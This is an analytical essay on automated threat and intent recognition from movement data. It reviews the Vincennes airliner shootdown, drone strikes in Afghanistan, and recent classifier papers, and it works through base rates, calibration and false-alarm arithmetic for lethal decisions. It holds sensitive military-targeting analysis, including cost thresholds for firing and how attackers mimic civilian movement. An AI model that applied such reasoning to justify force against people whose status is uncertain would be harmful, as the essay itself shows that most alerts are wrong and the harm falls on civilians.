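The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and weapons. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The airliner was climbing normally inside its assigned corridor, and the crew had the correct information on their screens. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed about 290 people.

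Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had received warnings of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend. About three minutes into the flight, an operator saw a transponder code that the crew associated with those fighters. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the operator had left his equipment interrogating the area around the airport. The equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computers never linked that code to the airliner and recorded only its civilian code.

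Reports of the plane's altitude were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the petty officer relaying its position began to call out that it was descending. According to the recorded data, it was climbing, from about 11,000 feet at that point to 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship and 13,500 feet when the missile hit. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have seen the climb on his read-out, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He told the investigators he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

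Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these memories to the falling aircraft, which passed that height 33 seconds after the missile struck. A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The team called this "scenario fulfillment". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly repeated the mistake when he at first described the plane as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

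Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one had not answered repeated warnings. Crist's view fits the captain's conduct better, because the captain had declined to fire at 20 miles when the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, so he was evidently still weighing the evidence.

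### How the beliefs survived

In all three cases there was reason to expect an attack. Fighters had killed a special forces soldier in the district around Khod a year earlier, and the Kabul strike followed the airport bombing. In 1987 an Iraqi attack had hit the frigate USS *Stark*, after which the US Navy revised its rules to emphasise that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing. A missed threat can make the next crew quicker to fire, and developers who retune a system after an attack may bias it in the same direction.

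The trouble came when observations that should have weakened the expectation stopped doing so. When the drone crew over Uruzgan could not see weapons, the pilot explained that men in the area hid them under their clothes. That may happen, but it cannot turn the absence of a visible weapon into evidence of one. Let *H* mean that the travellers are fighters and *E* that the camera shows a weapon. Then

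*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) × *P*(not *E*).

The probability before looking is a weighted average of the two probabilities after looking, so if seeing a weapon would raise it, not seeing one must lower it. Suppose the chance that the men are fighters is 50%, and that the camera would show an apparent weapon in 40% of groups of fighters and 5% of groups of civilians. An apparent weapon raises the chance to about 89%, and its absence lowers it to about 39%. With a poor camera, the absence of an apparent weapon would lower the chance by less, but could never raise it.

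Crowe's defence of the *Vincennes* is more careful. He pointed out that an attacker might use a civilian code as camouflage and might prefer a civilian air corridor. He was right, so neither the code nor the corridor could rule out an attack on its own. But both were still evidence that the aircraft was civilian, especially together with its climb. Crowe wrote that the captain was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise. An airliner has few ways to prove this when its pilot is probably not listening to the distress frequency.

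Doubt also disappeared as messages passed from person to person. In Uruzgan, the children that screeners reported became "possible children" and then adolescents, until someone on the ground team replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The captain asked for aircraft as a precaution, using a special forces label for an expected fight. Officers further along the chain dropped the qualifier and passed the request on as if the fight had already begun. Geographical Imaginations records that the helicopter crews took off believing they were going to help soldiers in contact with the enemy. By then one of them was describing trucks with heavy weapons.

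The screens on the *Vincennes* made the error harder to catch. An operator tagged the airliner "F-14" on the captain's large display, which could show the tag but not the altitude in real time. The admiral who approved the engagement from another ship had no usable live data link, so he too relied on the label and did not independently review the evidence.

A machine's alert could start the same process. If the first thing an operator sees is a box marked "threat", automation bias may lead him to accept the label, and confirmation bias would then help him find reasons for it.

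### What the cases give each side

The *Vincennes* is the best of these cases for supporters of fielding such systems. The ship's computers had the aircraft's altitude and civilian code right, but the crew got both wrong. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone. Software could have compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude and warned him that they disagreed. In Kabul, it could have checked the car's stops against a list of aid offices. Both are factual checks that don't require inferring anyone's intent.

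Opponents can reply that correctly measuring an aircraft's position and movement, as Aegis did, is different from knowing what the aircraft is about to do. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. Fogarty's team went further, stating in a warning it drafted for the Iranian government that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Aegis's accuracy on altitude is therefore no evidence that a machine can recognise hostile intent.

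Some people in these cases read the situation correctly. An officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly from past experience with such flights. His job was easier, since he was not in a gun battle and the plane was not heading for his ship. In the Uruzgan case, the screeners saw children, and the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. A weapon acting alone would have stopped only if its designers had foreseen such a sign and programmed the weapon to stop in response.

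These cases cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Investigators examined them because civilians had died, and comparable records of correct decisions are rarely public.

The cases do reveal a danger in training data. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that they had shot down an F-14, so a model trained on engagement records before anyone corrected them would have received the track of an airliner climbing steadily in its corridor, labelled as an attacking fighter. It would have learned from Uruzgan that vehicles driving away from soldiers are flanking them, and from Kabul that a day of errands is an attempt to evade surveillance. A test on similarly mislabelled records would have scored these mistakes as correct.

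Better sensors would not remove this problem, because the fault is in the labels. A developer also cannot assume that someone has already found the incorrect labels. US officers publicly defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks, while journalists gathered evidence against their account. Just Security notes that strikes in remote parts of Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia have seldom received such scrutiny. For each past engagement in a training set, a reviewer should therefore ask who decided that the target was a threat and whether anyone later checked who the people were.

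## How systems infer intent from movement

A radar or camera records an object's position at successive times, and a system has to turn these positions into a label such as "hostile". The system usually starts by computing features such as range, heading, speed and rate of turn. A classifier, which is a program fitted to labelled examples, then uses the features from a short stretch of the track to score each possible label. The system combines the scores from successive stretches so that one odd reading does not determine the label.

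*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system that infers intent from movement, for use by a combat aircraft that meets one other aircraft or a missile. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work. The paper reports that the system identifies the type of target with 88% accuracy and its intent with 93%. It explains each step in enough detail to show what those figures mean.

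### From track to label

The researchers knew of no public set of combat tracks, so they simulated 500 tracks for each of eight types of target. Each track lasts 20 seconds, and the system makes a new judgment every second.

It estimates the type first, from altitude, velocity, acceleration, rate of turn and how strongly the object reflects radar. The best of three classifiers was right 81% of the time on its own. Bombers were hard to tell from airliners, and military helicopters from civilian ones. For the bombers this is no surprise, because the simulated bomber and airliner had the same range of speeds and turn rates. (That range, 75 to 105 metres per second, is also less than half the speed at which a real airliner cruises.)

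The paper combines the classifiers using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of reasoning that can assign belief to a set of possibilities as well as to a single one. An ordinary classifier has to divide its belief between "bomber" and "airliner", but this system can assign some of it to "bomber or airliner" until better evidence arrives. Accuracy for type rose to 88% with this method. However, when scoring whole tracks, the paper counts "bomber or airliner" as correct for both aircraft. This is a fair way to reward the system for expressing uncertainty, but it means the accuracy figures do not measure how well the system tells airliners from bombers.

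The system then labels the target's behaviour "attacking" if the target is getting closer and pointing at the aircraft, and "non-attacking" otherwise. It combines this label with the type of target to assign one of three intent labels.

| Type of target | Attacking | Non-attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone, undecided pair or unknown | Hostile or suspicious (the definitions overlap) | Non-hostile |
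| Airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

### What the 93% measures

The accuracy for intent is the share of one-second stretches in which the system's label matched the label that these definitions assign. The paper's rules about closing and pointing determine which stretches count as attacking. The classifier's input includes the fraction of each second in which the same rules held, so it had to recover a definition from the quantities used in it. The simulated targets had no intentions, so the 93% accuracy is no evidence that the system can recognise a pilot who is about to attack.

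Combining evidence over time did not improve accuracy either. A simple decision tree that classified each second separately reached 93%. The standard Dempster–Shafer rule lowered accuracy to 85% because it kept using early evidence after the target had changed course. The paper's modified rule discards old evidence when new evidence differs sharply from it, which brought accuracy back to 93%.

The labels do not include evasion. A target running away counts as non-attacking, like one passing by, and its label then depends on its type. A fleeing civilian helicopter is non-hostile and a fleeing fighter is suspicious. In one worked example, a fighter's label changes from suspicious to hostile when it heads for the aircraft, then returns to suspicious and stays there as it flies away. This is sensible enough as a warning to a pilot, since a fighter can turn round. But the data do not record whether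 any target was trying to escape, so they cannot show how often the system mistakes evasion for a threat.

*Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 simulated hour-long scenarios, each with five enemy tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces on a real road network. Experts labelled the vehicles' intentions as attack, strike, reconnaissance, "action" or withdrawal. With complete data, the system matched the experts' labels 92.9% of the time. With some observations missing, it recognised 93.3% of attacks but only 87.0% of withdrawals. The paper doesn't report how the system classified the other withdrawals, so it is unclear whether it mistook any of them for attacks, which is the error at issue here.

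The test covered only six of the 40 scenarios (15%). Every vehicle in the simulation was a known enemy, which soldiers may attack even when it is withdrawing. A label for withdrawal is useful to a commander in that setting, but the test does not show that a system could recognise a family driving away from a checkpoint.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a system that sorts simulated drone flights into six kinds of intent with 94.9% accuracy. A trivial method using eight summary statistics reaches 89.9%, so the elaborate model adds five percentage points. The abstract still reports 96.1% accuracy for the whole detection system, but a note in the revised version explains that no such figure can be given, because the data for the different sensors came from unrelated collections.

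### When evader and attacker produce the same track

Better simulations and baselines would still leave the case in which a frightened crew and an attacking crew produce the same observations. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the consequence. Let *A* mean that the boat is attacking, *E* that it is only evading, and *x* everything the sensors have recorded. Then

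*P*(*A* | *x*) / *P*(*E* | *x*) = (*P*(*x* | *A*) / *P*(*x* | *E*)) × (*P*(*A*) / *P*(*E*)).

The last term is the odds of an attack before anyone looks at the track. The term before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how often attackers and evaders produce such a track. Suppose one boat in 50 is an attacker and the rest are evaders, so the odds are 1 to 49. If both groups produce this track equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49.

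The classifier will produce a score anyway. If half of the training examples with this track were attackers, a well-fitted classifier will put the chance of an attack at about 50%, even if the true share at sea is 2%. The score then reflects the developer's choice of examples. Bhutia and colleagues' data contain as many air-to-air missiles as airliners, which is convenient for training but unlike real air traffic. The number of false alerts depends heavily on the true share of attackers.

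Attackers and evaders rarely produce a given track exactly equally often. If attackers turn a little more sharply on average, they might produce this track three times as often as evaders. The odds of an attack would then rise to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%, so the track would be some evidence of an attack, but an attack would still be unlikely. To claim a ratio of 3 or of 300, a developer needs recorded cases of both attackers and evaders, and none of these three systems was tested on real examples of both.

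### Making the observations differ

The argument applies only to data already collected. A signal to stop can produce new data, because it gives innocent people a reason to behave differently from attackers. Suppose that 80% of innocent crews stop after a clear signal, but only 10% of attackers do. If the boat stops, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and the odds of an attack fall from 1:49 to 1:392. If it keeps going, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the chance of an attack rises to about 8%. The signal clears most of the innocent boats, which is a large gain, but an operator who treated failure to stop as proof of an attack would still be wrong about eleven times in twelve.

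The figures are invented, and the real ones depend on whether crews hear and understand the signal. A fishing crew may have no working radio or may not know the language. A warning shot may frighten people into running. If innocent crews ignore a signal as often as attackers do, the ratio goes back to 1.

Waiting helps if evaders and attackers eventually move differently. An evader usually wants to increase the distance, whereas most attackers must at some point come within range. But the difference may appear late. In Bayizere's simulated drone attacks, the features that distinguish an attack emerge only in the last few seconds of a 30-second window, which leaves an operator little time to use them.

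Waiting can also raise confidence without adding information. Suppose that each second of track puts 0.6 of the belief on "hostile" and leaves 0.4 undecided. Under the standard Dempster–Shafer rule, two such readings raise the belief in "hostile" to 0.84, and five raise it to 0.99. That is correct if the readings are independent, but successive seconds of one steady track are nearly copies of each other, so the system would be counting a single piece of evidence five times. Bhutia and colleagues present rising confidence as an advantage of their method, but it is an advantage only to the extent that each second adds new information. The officers who watched the wrong car in Kabul for eight hours had the same problem, though they used no such formula.

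Another sensor helps if it measures something that differs between the two groups. An operator learns more from a camera that shows nets and fish boxes than from a second radar tracking the same path.

### A transponder that goes silent

A gap in a ship's transponder signal may have an innocent cause, even though it can look like a decision to hide. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists two such causes: too many ships transmitting in one area, and poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11 to 16% of the unseen fishing activity to transponders being deliberately switched off, and most of the rest to technical causes such as thin satellite coverage.

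Crews also have several motives for deliberately switching off their transponders. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion transponder messages from 2017 to 2019 and found more than 55,000 gaps that looked intentional. They then compared where boats went silent with where boats fished.

Some of the pattern suggested illegal fishing. Gaps in tracking signals clustered near the edges of other countries' waters, and one vessel, the *Oyang 77*, had switched off its signal nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coastguard caught it fishing illegally. But one type of tuna boat went silent mostly near areas of pirate activity, and American trawlers off Alaska, which the authorities could still follow through a separate system, were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The study could not confirm which gaps were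 illegal.

Going dark is therefore evasion only when it is deliberate, and even then the boat may be hiding from criminals. Going dark is also weak evidence that a crew is about to use force, because none of the motives that Welch and colleagues examined involved an attack.

### Labels, changing conditions and imitation

A developer who trains a system on such gaps in transmission has to label them. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026), a study of ship detection from satellite radar, begins by describing dark vessels as ships that switch off their transmitters on purpose to evade tracking and engage in activities such as smuggling and illegal fishing. Its method only estimates a ship's size and class to judge whether the ship should be transmitting, and then looks for a matching signal. If a developer labels the output with the opening description,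 the system will treat every unmatched ship as suspected of smuggling or similar activity.

Such a label records what an analyst believed, just as the *Vincennes* crew's mistaken report of an F-14 recorded what they believed. Suppose that 100 cases in a test are labelled "threat", but 10 of them were really evaders. A system that repeats every label scores 100%, while one that correctly identifies the 10 evaders and labels the rest as threats scores 90%. A developer who relies on these scores will choose the worse system. Larger data sets do not correct this problem, because only random labelling errors tend to cancel out as examples accumulate. If analysts regularly mistake evasion for threat, a system trained on more of their labels will make the same mistake more reliably.

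Even accurate labels go out of date. *Great Hormuz escape* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported in Gulf News in August 2026 that about 80% of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was sailing dark. Tankers were switching off their transponders to reduce the danger from Iranian drones, and the US military was supporting the crossings. One of them, the supertanker *Kiku*, had been hit by a drone a month before it went dark (CNN, 2026). *The U.S. is using an Iranian smuggling tactic to sneak oil out* (Dalatey, Saul and colleagues, 2026) reported that the US military had also overseen scores of secretive ship-to-ship oil transfers. A model that had learned from earlier years that switched-off transponders and transfers at sea suggested smuggling would have flagged tankers that the US military was supporting.

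The reverse error is also possible. If most ships are not transmitting, a model retrained on that traffic may treat silence as normal and keep doing so after the danger has passed. How unusual silence is also depends on location. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) reports that about 21% of vessels in the Baltic were untracked in data from 2017 to 2021, but assumes that every vessel in the Kiel Canal transmits. If that assumption is right, a silent vessel would be much more unusual in the canal than on the open Baltic.

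Unlike random change, adversaries can study what civilians do and copy it. Attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies aboard to look like a crew. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tests a defence that compares how a boat looks on camera with how it moves on radar. It flags a boat that looks like a pleasure craft but does not move like one. To avoid being flagged, an attacker must imitate civilian movement as well as appearance, which can delay him.

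Reifschneider used real tracks of harmless boats but had to simulate the attacks, since no track of a real one is public. His checks wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. The checks flag unusual movement, which includes more than threats. A family frightened by a patrol boat may speed up in a way that is unusual for a pleasure craft, and the checks have no separate label for that. The model of normal movement is based on one week of American traffic in June 2023, so anyone using it elsewhere would have to refit it.

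Deliberate imitation pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Testing with random noise does not measure how well a system resists imitation. When Bhutia and colleagues added increasing noise to their data, accuracy for intent fell gradually from 93% to 75%, but the noise was not designed to make a bomber look like an airliner. They acknowledge that their method does not model deception.

### Abstention and confidence

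Whether a system should abstain depends on the chance of a threat and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability of a threat, *a* the cost of a false alarm, *b* the cost of a missed threat, and *c* the cost of abstaining, such as delay or the effort of a closer look. Flagging has an expected cost of *a*(1 − *p*), and not flagging has one of *bp*. Abstaining is cheapest when

*c*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*a*.

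If both mistakes carry a penalty of 10 and abstaining carries a penalty of 2, the system should abstain whenever *p* is between 20% and 80%. If the danger of delay raises the penalty for abstaining to 5, that range disappears. Urgency can therefore make abstaining seem too harmful, but the law still protects a person whose status is in doubt, whatever penalties are chosen.

Systems abstain for different reasons. Bhutia and colleagues' system can report that a target is one of two similar types without choosing between them. Reifschneider's checks abstain when the track is too short or when they have no model for the type of boat. He criticises classifiers that must assign every track to a class, even one unlike anything in their training data. But uncertainty about whether a boat is evading or attacking does not make his own checks abstain. A supplier who advertises abstention may mean any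 of these things, but a reviewer needs a system that abstains when it cannot tell evasion from attack.

How an abstention is handled afterwards matters just as much. In Bhutia and colleagues' scheme, "unknown" and "bomber or airliner" both count as medium threats. An airliner that the system cannot tell from a bomber would then meet the definition of "hostile" by flying towards the aircraft. The law of armed conflict resolves doubt the other way, by presuming civilian status. To compare methods, Bhutia and colleagues also convert beliefs back into ordinary probabilities by splitting undecided belief equally among the three intent labels, so complete ignorance would become a one-in-three chance of "hostile".

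Bayizere found a fault in how his own system combined its detectors' results. Each detector reported a label and its confidence in that label, and the system treated high confidence as a sign of danger even when the label was "no drone". When three detectors all correctly found nothing, the threat score was 0.68, which falls in the second-highest of his five alert levels. He corrected the fault but describes the alert thresholds as uncalibrated.

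A system is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be threats. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.9 to a group of cases of which only 60% are threats. Under the costs above, it should abstain on these cases, but it will flag them all. An uncalibrated score therefore cannot stand in for abstention, because nobody knows which scores indicate that the system cannot tell whether a case is a threat.

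Some methods limit overconfidence without achieving calibration. Ma and colleagues penalise overconfident predictions during training, and their system's reported uncertainty rises as more data go missing, as it should. However, they do not check whether its confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct. Bhutia and colleagues assign a share of belief to uncertainty equal to each classifier's overall error rate, so a classifier's output gets the same allowance for doubt whether the object is an obvious missile or an airliner that is hard to identify.

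To check calibration, a tester needs cases with known outcomes and should check evaders separately. For example, a system might give 100 boats a threat score of 0.8. If all 50 boats that came straight on were threats, and 30 of the 50 that turned away were too, then 80 of the 100 were threats and the score looks perfectly calibrated, even though only 60% of the boats that turned away were threats.

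When evaders and attackers produce identical tracks, even a perfectly calibrated system can only report the share of attackers among boats with those tracks, which is 2% in the earlier example. That figure is accurate as long as the share stays at 2%.

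## Calculating how many alerts will be wrong

A supplier usually reports how often a system labels vessels correctly, but a crew that receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts turn out to be real threats. That share depends on the base rate of threats among vessels as well as on the system, and it can be very low even when the system labels most vessels correctly.

### An invented example

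Suppose a system tracks 10,000 vessels. (All the numbers here are invented.) Twenty are threats, 480 are harmless evaders and 9,500 are ordinary vessels. The system flags 95% of the threats. Because it cannot tell threats from evaders, it also flags 95% of the evaders. It flags 1% of the ordinary vessels.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless evaders | 480 | 456 | 24 |
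| Ordinary vessels | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 570 | 9,430 |

The system classifies 9,448 of the 10,000 vessels correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. But only 19 of its 570 alerts (3.3%) are correct. The other 551 are false alarms, or 29 for every correct alert.

Accuracy is high because most of the vessels counted are ordinary. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate but would miss every attack.

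Ordinary vessels are the largest group, but removing all 95 of their false alarms would still leave 456 flagged evaders beside the 19 threats, and only 4% of alerts would be right. If the system instead kept those 95 false alarms but flagged just 10% of the evaders, 11.7% of its alerts would be right. Even if it flagged no evaders, only one alert in six would be right. Most of the false alarms therefore come from confusing evasion with threat, and no program can fix this when the two produce the same track.

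A test with an unrealistic mix of vessels can hide how many alerts will be wrong. Suppose the supplier tests the same system on 1,000 threats and 1,000 ordinary vessels, with no evaders. The system will score 97% for accuracy, and 99% of its alerts will be right, but at sea 97% of its alerts will be wrong. This can happen without any cheating by the supplier, because the system flags each kind of vessel at the same rate in both settings and only the mix differs. A reviewer should ask for those rates, then recalculate the share of wrong alerts using the mix expected in the planned area.

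The system in this example would still be useful to a patrol that can check 570 vessels but not 10,000. Threats are nearly 17 times as common among the flagged vessels as in the traffic as a whole, and only one threat remains among the 9,430 vessels that the system did not flag.

### Figures from real screening

Officials have published few figures on alerts about imminent attack, but border agencies have some for other kinds of alert, and false alarms usually outnumber correct ones. On US land borders, about 90% of responses to ground-sensor alerts turned out to be false alarms, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005), which reports the findings of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Agents spent many hours investigating legitimate activity. The inspector general's own report, DHS OIG's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), describes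 how staff responded to an alert by manually pointing a camera at the sensor, if one was close enough, and how agents went out to investigate. The equipment is long out of date, but the case shows that an agency can tolerate mostly wrong alerts when it responds by investigating.

Air passenger screening in the European Union has a similar record. Police units automatically compare airline booking records with databases and with patterns they associate with serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved on review to be wrong matches (CJEU 2022). The system flagged 0.59% of all passengers in 2019, and officials passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities, according to figures quoted by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

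The court held that these errors did not make the system unfit for its purpose, but that its fitness essentially depended on officials checking the matches properly. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) objects that the court never said how many false alarms would be too many. It also criticises the court for ignoring the base rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alert by the system's accuracy without considering how rare its targets are. The objection is sound. Careful review can remove false matches before they do harm, but the system will keep producing them because terrorists are rare among passengers.

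Newer German figures show how much the error rate depends on what counts as a correct alert. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a written answer from the federal government to parliament, reports that the system processed data on about 177 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. It flagged 247,042 cases for review, and officials confirmed 100,406 of them, or 41%. Police acted on an arrest warrant in only 1,556 cases, or one for every 159 cases flagged and every 114,000 passengers. Not every search was aimed at an arrest, so the other confirmed cases were not all mistakes. Only 4,615 of the flagged cases came from patterns of travel, the nearest equivalent to inferring intent from movement. The government did not say how many of those were confirmed.

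Human observers have had trouble with rare threats too. From 2004 to 2008, officers at US airports watched passengers for suspicious behaviour and referred 152,000 of them for extra screening. According to a government audit reported by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, police arrested about 1,100 of them, and officials found no direct link to terrorism or any threat to aviation. At least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through airports with the programme, and the officers caught none of them. The auditors could not tell whether random selection would have produced as many arrests.

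### Smugglers and threats at sea

The best maritime figures come from a US Coast Guard letter, which Malashenko's *Fact Check* (2025) reproduces. Between September 2024 and October 2025, the Coast Guard stopped 212 vessels it suspected of smuggling drugs. It found no contraband on 41 of them (19%), and 24 of those did not appear to have committed any federal crime.

An 81% success rate is far better than anything at the airports. But the Coast Guard had already selected these boats, often with the help of intelligence, so the figure is not a base rate for boats in general. A system that watches all traffic would start from a much lower base rate. It is also unclear what counts as success. *Is Rand Paul right ...* (Putterman, 2025), a PolitiFact fact check, reports a separate official measure, the rate of "drug disruption", which rose from 59% in fiscal year 2021 to 73% in 2024. The Coast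 Guard did not tell Putterman whether a boat that throws its cargo overboard counts.

According to the letter, officers used non-lethal force on 105 occasions to warn or disable vessels that would not comply, and lethal force against none of the 212. *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (Hill, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that in five years the Coast Guard had shot and killed one smuggling suspect during an interdiction, after a ramming that endangered its crew. These figures suggest that refusing to stop is a poor predictor of attack, even among suspected smugglers. They do not prove that every other boat was harmless, because crews can survive a real threat without killing anyone.

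So a system that flagged the same 212 boats would be right 81% of the time if "threat" meant "carrying contraband", and perhaps almost never if it meant "about to use force". According to Hill, the US military destroyed 22 vessels and killed 83 people in its campaign against alleged drug boats from September to November 2025. If the military chose its targets only as accurately as the Coast Guard did, about four of those boats carried no drugs. It may have chosen better. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher whom Putterman interviewed, said that people may demand much more certainty before shooting than before boarding.

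### When acting on an alert pays

How certain a crew should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a boat is a threat, *w* the cost of wrongful action against a harmless boat, and *m* the cost of a missed threat. As in the earlier sum for abstention, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w* and holding back has one of *pm*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*w* < *pm*, which rearranges to

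*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

In the invented example, *p* for a flagged boat is 19/570, or one in 30. Acting on an alert therefore does less harm on average than ignoring it only if a missed threat is more than 29 times as harmful as a wrongful action. This ratio equals the number of false alarms per real threat given earlier, because each threat stopped has to make up for 29 wrongful actions.

The rule assumes that action always works. If action stops only a fraction *e* of attacks, the threshold becomes *w* / (*w* + *em*). If it works half the time, a missed threat would have to be 58 times as harmful as a wrongful action to justify acting.

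Suppose the action is to divert an aircraft for a few minutes to take a closer look. Missing an attack could easily be a thousand times worse than the diversion. The threshold is then 0.1%, so an alert with a 3.3% chance of being right is well worth checking.

Now suppose the action is to destroy the boat, and that each boat carries four people. A crew that fired on every alert would kill 2,204 people on harmless boats to stop 19 attacks. Leaving out the attackers' deaths, firing would kill as many people as it saved if each attack would otherwise have killed 116. Most attacks by small boats would kill fewer. But the truck bomb in Beirut killed 241, so a commander who feared something on that scale could use the formula to justify firing.

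That justification compares shooting only with doing nothing, but a patrol can often take a closer look by signalling the boat to stop and seeing what happens. Under the invented response rates used earlier, 80% of innocent crews and 10% of attackers stop after a clear signal. About 110 of the 551 harmless boats therefore keep going, along with 17 of the 19 attackers. A boat that keeps going has a 13% chance of being a threat, up from 3.3% before the signal. That is a large improvement from a radio call, but nearly seven out of eight of the remaining boats are still harmless.

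Wrongful action can do serious harm even when nobody is aboard the target. In February 2026 the US border agency fired a laser at a suspected drug cartel drone near El Paso, and an unnamed official said that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026). Michigan Public later reported that the laser hit no target, which conflicts with the earlier account. The firing led aviation regulators to halt air traffic in the area. About two weeks later the military shot down one of the border agency's own drones, and the regulators closed more airspace. An estimate of *w* that included only the price of a balloon would have left out most of the harm, including the airspace closures.

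### Unknown and changing base rates

The calculation needs a base rate, which is often unknown because officers learn very little about the boats they let pass. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), the Coast Guard measures its success against the "known" flow of cocaine and migrants. That total excludes undetected smugglers. Checking a random sample of unflagged vessels, where the law allows it, would give a better estimate, but the sample would have to be very large for rare threats.

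A reviewer without a reliable base rate can still try several and see whether the decision changes. The table shows results for the invented system at several base rates, with 10,000 tracks in each case.

| Change to the example | Right alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right | False alarms per right alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 551 | 3.3% | 29 |
| Threats ten times rarer | 2 | 551 | 0.3% | 290 |
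| Threats ten times more common | 190 | 549 | 26% | 2.9 |
| Threats ten times and evaders five times more common | 190 | 2,354 | 7.5% | 12 |

If missing a threat is a thousand times worse than checking a boat, checking is worthwhile in every row, but the case for shooting changes by a factor of 100 between the second and third rows. If a supplier's argument for automatic force works only at one base rate, the reviewer should ask what evidence supports that rate.

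Base rates can also rise suddenly. According to GAO, known migration by sea to the United States averaged about 8,200 people a year from 2015 to 2021, then rose to about 34,000 a year in 2022 and 2023. The Coast Guard sent more ships and aircraft in response, which may have increased the number of migrants it knew about. A threshold set in 2021 would have relied on a rate about a quarter of the one recorded over the next two years.

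If one boat in a group has just opened fire, the others are more likely to be hostile, and a crew that still assumed the peacetime rate of threats would react too slowly. But gunfire also frightens harmless crews. The last row of the table includes both effects: threats are ten times more common, but so many harmless crews flee that more than nine in ten alerts are still wrong.

A warning of an attack is a weaker reason to raise the assumed base rate of threats than an actual attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* had received such a warning before they shot down the airliner. If a crew wrongly believes that threats have become ten times more common, it will estimate a 26% chance that an alert is right, when the actual chance is 3.3%. A commander should therefore decide beforehand what evidence justifies raising the assumed base rate and when to lower it again.

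### Whose costs, and whether to count them

The people on the boat suffer most of the harm from wrongful action, while the patrol and those it protects suffer the harm from a missed threat. The armed force that chooses the ratio between *w* and *m* belongs to the second group. It may sincerely think a missed attack is 29 times as bad as a wrongful strike, but the fishermen, whom nobody usually asks, would probably choose another number.

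False alarms are also unevenly spread among harmless people. In the example, the system flags 5.5% of harmless vessels overall, but 1% of those with ordinary crews and 95% of those with frightened crews. Even at the 1% rate, a fisherman who makes 100 trips has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the risk on each trip is independent.

In targeting, too, a low error rate produces many errors when volume is high. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that some error is unavoidable in systems that work with probabilities. They cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the war with Iran, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At 1,000 targets an hour, a system that was right 99% of the time would still produce ten wrong targets every hour.

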